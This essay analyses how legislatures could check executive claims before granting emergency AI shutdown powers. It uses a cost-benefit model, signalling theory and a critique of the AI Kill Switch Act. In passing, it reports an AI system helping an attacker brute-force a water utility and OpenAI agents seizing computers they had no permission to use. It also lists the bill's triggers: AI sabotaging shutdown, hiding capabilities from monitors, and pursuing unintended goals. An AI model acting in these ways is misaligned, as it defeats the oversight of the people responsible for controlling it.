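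Delay could matter more in a future attack. According to Liu, Kurt Gaudette of the industrial security firm Dragos told senators in September that AI was "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on utilities. He gave the example of a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, where an AI system directed an attacker to the network that controlled the equipment and rapidly tried thousands of passwords. The attempt failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. If a utility hadn't taken that precaution, an hour's delay could matter a great deal, although changing the passwords might still be faster than a shutdown order.

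Waiting also carries little risk if somebody can already stop the system. *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress* (Giella, 2026) quotes Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, making roughly this argument against kill switches. He told NBC News that AI systems could not yet "autonomously grab computers" and resist being shut down, and that policymakers should require monitoring instead. In July, OpenAI's agents did take control of computers they had no permission to use, but people eventually shut them out. Whether the operator can still switch off a particular system is one of the most useful facts a check could establish on the first day, because it largely determines how long lawmakers can wait.

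### A model of the delay

A simple model can compare the harm of waiting with the harm of granting a power based on a false account. The numbers below are invented, and harm is in arbitrary units. These could stand for money, lives or lost liberty, though choosing one scale for all three would be controversial.

| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the official account is true | 0.8 |
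| h | Harm per hour of waiting, if it is true | 0.5 |
| t | Hours the check takes | To be found |
| W | Harm of granting the power on a false account | 100 |
| M | Harm of refusing the power when the account is true | 200 |
| s | Chance that the check confirms a true account | 0.95 |
| c | Chance that the check exposes a false account | 0.7 |

Suppose that the legislature would grant the power if nobody checked, and that it will follow the result if somebody does. Checking first pays when

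p·h·t + p(1−s)M < (1−p)c·W

The left side is the expected harm from checking, which is the harm done during the wait plus the harm of refusing a power the country needed because the check wrongly rejected a true account. The right side is the expected harm avoided when the check exposes a false account.

With the example numbers, each hour of waiting adds a loss of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Wrong rejections add a loss of 0.8 × 0.05 × 200 = 8, and the benefit of the check is 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 = 14. The check is therefore worth a delay of t hours if 0.4t + 8 is less than 14, which holds for any delay under 15 hours.

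If the check confirmed the account, the chance that it was true would rise from 80% to about 93%. If the check rejected it, the chance would fall to about 22%.

If the government made its request at noon on Monday, the fifteen-hour limit would expire at three o'clock on Tuesday morning. In that time, staff could read the bill, and an institute that already knew the model might give a first opinion. Investigators could not even finish collecting the logs unless somebody had prepared them in advance.

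### Granting a temporary power first

Lawmakers can get more time by granting a provisional authority, a narrow emergency power that starts at once and lapses on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. On Monday evening they might let the government order one named developer, and the cloud companies renting out the machines, to suspend one named system for a week. They would check the claim while the order was in force.

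Suppose the suspension prevents 80% of the hourly harm if the account is true, and does 0.1 of harm an hour if the account is false, because customers lose a safe system. The expected harm per hour is then 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.08 from the harm that continues, plus 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 from an unnecessary suspension, for a total of 0.1 instead of 0.4. The time limit rises from 15 hours to 60, or midnight on Wednesday. Cleared staff, a safety institute and a red team with a narrow question could all contribute by then.

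Changing one number at a time shows which ones matter most.

| Change to the example | Limit if lawmakers simply wait | Limit with provisional authority |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15 hours | 60 hours |
| Harm per hour doubles to 1 | 7.5 hours | 33 hours |
| The account is 70% likely to be true | 40 hours | 140 hours |
| The account is 90% likely to be true | Never worth checking | Never worth checking |
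| The check confirms 99% of true accounts | 31 hours | 124 hours |
| The check confirms 90% of true accounts | Never worth checking | Never worth checking |
| The check exposes 90% of false accounts | 25 hours | 100 hours |
| The check exposes 50% of false accounts | 5 hours | 20 hours |
| The power does twice as much harm if the account is false | 50 hours | 200 hours |

In the example, a check that rejects one true account in ten is not worth having even if it is instant, because most accounts are true and refusing a needed power does the most damage. Advisers should therefore distinguish "we could not confirm this" from "this is false". When a result is inconclusive, lawmakers could extend the narrow power for a few days instead of refusing everything. If that halved the harm of a wrong rejection, the limit on delay with provisional authority would rise from 60 hours to 100, ignoring the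 small harm from the extension itself.

The chance that the account is true matters almost as much, and members have to estimate it before the check. A member who puts it at 90% only because the government's briefing was persuasive is relying on the account that needs testing. Members could make a better estimate by considering how often similar claims have proved true and whether independent evidence already supports this one, though there are too few past cases of AI crises to give a firm figure.

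The hourly harm affects how long a check can take, but not whether an instant check would be worthwhile. The model holds that harm constant, which may be wrong for a system that is copying itself. If the harm doubled every day, the time limits would fall to about 12 hours without provisional authority and 37 hours with it.

How much harm a false account can do depends partly on how lawmakers write the power. Paul objected to Kennedy's bill because an open-ended requirement might force doctors to build kill switches into software that analyses prescriptions. An order that names one system and lasts a week avoids most of this problem.

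### Why people tell fewer lies when they expect a check

A check can also do some good before anyone carries it out. In *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled what happens when no check is possible. A sender knows something, and a receiver must act on what the sender says but cannot verify it. The sender loses nothing by talking, and the two want slightly different things.

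In a simple model, a crisis has a severity from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely beforehand. The legislature wants to grant a power that matches the severity, so it would grant a power of 0.4 for a crisis of 0.4. The executive always wants 0.1 more. If members believed any number they heard, the executive would report 0.5 when the truth was 0.4. Members would learn to discount its numbers, and it would exaggerate further, until its precise numbers were useless.

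Crawford and Sobel showed that vaguer messages can still be credible. In this example, the executive can credibly convey only whether the severity is above or below 0.3. Members respond with the midpoint of the range they hear, 0.15 or 0.65. When the severity is exactly 0.3, the executive wants a power of 0.4, which is equally far from both responses. It prefers the larger response when the severity is above 0.3 and the smaller one when it is below, so it has no reason to lie. If the executive wanted at least 0.25 more power than the legislature did, members could learn nothing from what it said.

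It also matters whether a claim serves the speaker's interests. Giella reports that in November 2026, after outages hit Microsoft, the Federal Aviation Administration and CNN, Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton said officials had investigated and ruled out a cyberattack or a coordinated operation by another state. That statement would be fairly believable from a government seeking new emergency powers, because it weakens the case for them, but less so from a government that expects blame for failing to stop an attack. Members could not tell from the statement alone which motive was stronger.

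The political scientists Thomas Gilligan and Keith Krehbiel argued in *Collective Decisionmaking and Standing Committees* (1987) that a chamber of Congress may give a committee some influence over the outcome because the committee would otherwise have little reason to do the demanding work of becoming expert. Their 1989 article *Asymmetric Information and Legislative Rules with a Heterogeneous Committee* showed that a chamber can learn more when its experts lean in opposite directions, since each has a reason to correct the other's exaggeration. This supports letting both parties approve the people who carry out a check.

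In Crawford and Sobel's model, the sender faces no penalty for lying, but a check can introduce one. Suppose the executive gains G if a false account succeeds and loses L if it is exposed. Lying is worthwhile only if (1−c)G is greater than c·L, where c is the chance of exposure. If that chance is 70%, a loss of about 43% of the gain is enough to deter the lie, but if it is 20%, the loss would have to be more than four times the gain. The loss could include refusal of the power, public embarrassment and less trust next time.

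Following the delay model could weaken the deterrent effect of checks. If people lie less because they expect a check, the share of true accounts might rise from 80% to 90%. At 90%, under the model, the better choice is to grant the power without a check. But a legislature that skipped checks for this reason would remove the incentive to be honest, and false accounts would become more common again. The usual solution is to commit in advance, in this case through a standing rule that every request for an emergency AI power gets a check. The rule would keep the deterrent even when members were inclined to believe a request.

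An executive with a true account would have a reason to support such a rule. The executive could shorten the check considerably by arriving on Monday with the logs, a list of witnesses and a clear statement of what it didn't know.

This reasoning applies to deliberate lies more than to honest mistakes. The first misreading of the Tonkin intercepts was probably a mistake, and the prospect of a check might only have made the analysts more careful. People may also switch to claims that nobody can test, such as a forecast of what an AI system will do next year. And an honest official who expected punishment for an uncertain warning might give it too late. The penalty should therefore apply to hiding or altering evidence, not to being wrong.

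### Testing the Kill Switch bill

The *AI Kill Switch Act* of July 2026 would remove the delay by settling in advance who may order a shutdown, so Congress would not have to vote during a crisis. A supporter quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu praised the sponsors for acting "before a crisis forces the question". Lieu, whom House Democrats elected as caucus chair on 18 November, wanted the bill passed before the current Congress ended. At the end of November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

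The power would be fast, but it would not be provisional, because neither the authority nor an order under it has an expiry date.

**The trigger.** In the text from the U.S. House of Representatives, the Secretary of Homeland Security may act after determining that one of four things has occurred outside testing:

- a system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- it does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
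- it conceals a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Only the clause on deaths and damage requires harm. A coding agent that hid one failed test from a monitor might qualify as an incident under the concealment clause. The order must be proportionate to the incident, which ought to prevent a shutdown over something so small, but the Secretary would decide what was proportionate. The bill also sets no standard of evidence for deciding that an incident took place.

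In other respects the trigger is too narrow. The incident must already have occurred, so strong evidence that a system was about to escape would not be enough. Even without its exemption for testing, the bill might not cover an incident like July's. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill applies to systems offered to outsiders, whereas OpenAI had not released the main model involved in the attack.

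After an order, the Secretary must confirm through an audit, on-site inspection or other technical review that the developer obeyed, and can issue subpoenas. Congress would benefit from the evidence these strong powers produce, but the bill does not require the Secretary to include it in the report to Congress, which has no deadline.

An order could remain in force until the Secretary withdrew it or a court intervened. The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary, who issued the order, to reconsider. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and silence counts as a refusal. The company could therefore have to obey the order for a week while it waits for an answer. It also has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order. The bill gives this right only to the company, so a hospital that depended on the system would need another legal route to challenge the order.

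A few amendments would turn the power into a provisional authority:

- An order would lapse after seven days unless both chambers voted to continue it.
- The Secretary would send the order, the reasons and a list of the evidence to named committees within 24 hours.
- The legislature's own team could examine that evidence, including the results of the Secretary's inspections.
- Orders could reach unreleased models and the cloud companies running copies, but would have to name the systems they covered.

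The check would need to finish in the first two or three days, which would leave members time to debate the result.

What happens if Congress does nothing matters a great deal. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an emergency continues if the president renews it each year, and Congress can end it sooner only by passing a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both chambers voted to end President Trump's emergency on the Mexican border, but he vetoed the resolution and the House fell short of the two-thirds needed to override him. If an AI order instead expired unless Congress voted to extend it, the president would have to win a majority to keep it.

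That default would create the opposite risk, because a minority in the Senate could let a justified order lapse by refusing to end debate. The law should therefore limit debate and guarantee a vote in both chambers before the seventh day.

### Temporary powers that become permanent

Critics of provisional authority can point to many temporary powers that lasted. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in November 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act within eight days. It was to last six months, but Parliament kept renewing or replacing it until a permanent law took effect in 2001. In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006.

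The Protect America Act shows that an expiry date can also work. Congress extended the act once, by 15 days. In February 2008 the House voted down another extension and let the act lapse. Under the Senate's amendment, published by GovInfo, surveillance that officials had already authorised could continue until each authorisation ran out. This gave Congress time to argue without an abrupt loss of intelligence. The replacement it passed in July gave a court a larger role in approving the surveillance.

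The critics still have a point about what happened next, since Congress renewed the replacement law's main power in 2012, 2018 and 2024. An expiry date makes lawmakers vote again, but if they have learned nothing new by then, they will probably vote the same way. Germany tried a shorter expiry period during the pandemic. Under a 2021 law, the Bundestag's declaration of a national epidemic expired after three months unless members renewed it, and they let it expire that November.

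A provisional AI power should expire within days, and legislators should have the check's findings before they vote on renewing it. The law could also allow only one or two renewals. To keep the power longer, the government would have to seek an ordinary law, with hearings and amendments. These rules would not stop a determined majority, but they would give opponents a dated finding and a recorded vote at each renewal.

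### Harms that cannot wait

Some attacks will happen faster than any legislature can vote. A system that can take over a company's servers in 13 hours could do most of its damage before members return to the capital. Even provisional authority granted that evening would come too late.

Others can usually act before a legislature does. A developer can switch off its own model, a cloud company can cut off machines rented under a false name, and officials can use existing laws. In June the Commerce Department restricted two Anthropic models without needing a new vote in Congress. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports that the government did not publish the order. That made the order harder to judge afterwards, although publishing it would not have delayed the restrictions.

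If existing powers fall short, a legislature can create a standing authority in advance, as the Kill Switch bill would, and have somebody check each use of it within days. The check would come too late to prevent a mistaken shutdown, but it could end one after a few days, and officials who expected it would have a reason to keep good records.

Lawmakers should also test a claim that there is no time to check. They could ask the executive what will happen in the next 24 hours without the new power, who could prevent it under existing law, and whether anyone has asked them to. An official who knows the situation should be able to answer within an hour. If the answers show that only the new power would help, lawmakers should grant a narrow version of it at once.

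That first version should allow only actions that people can undo. The government could suspend a system, isolate the machines or freeze an account, but it could not delete the model or its logs until the check was complete, because that could destroy evidence of whether the claims about the crisis were true.
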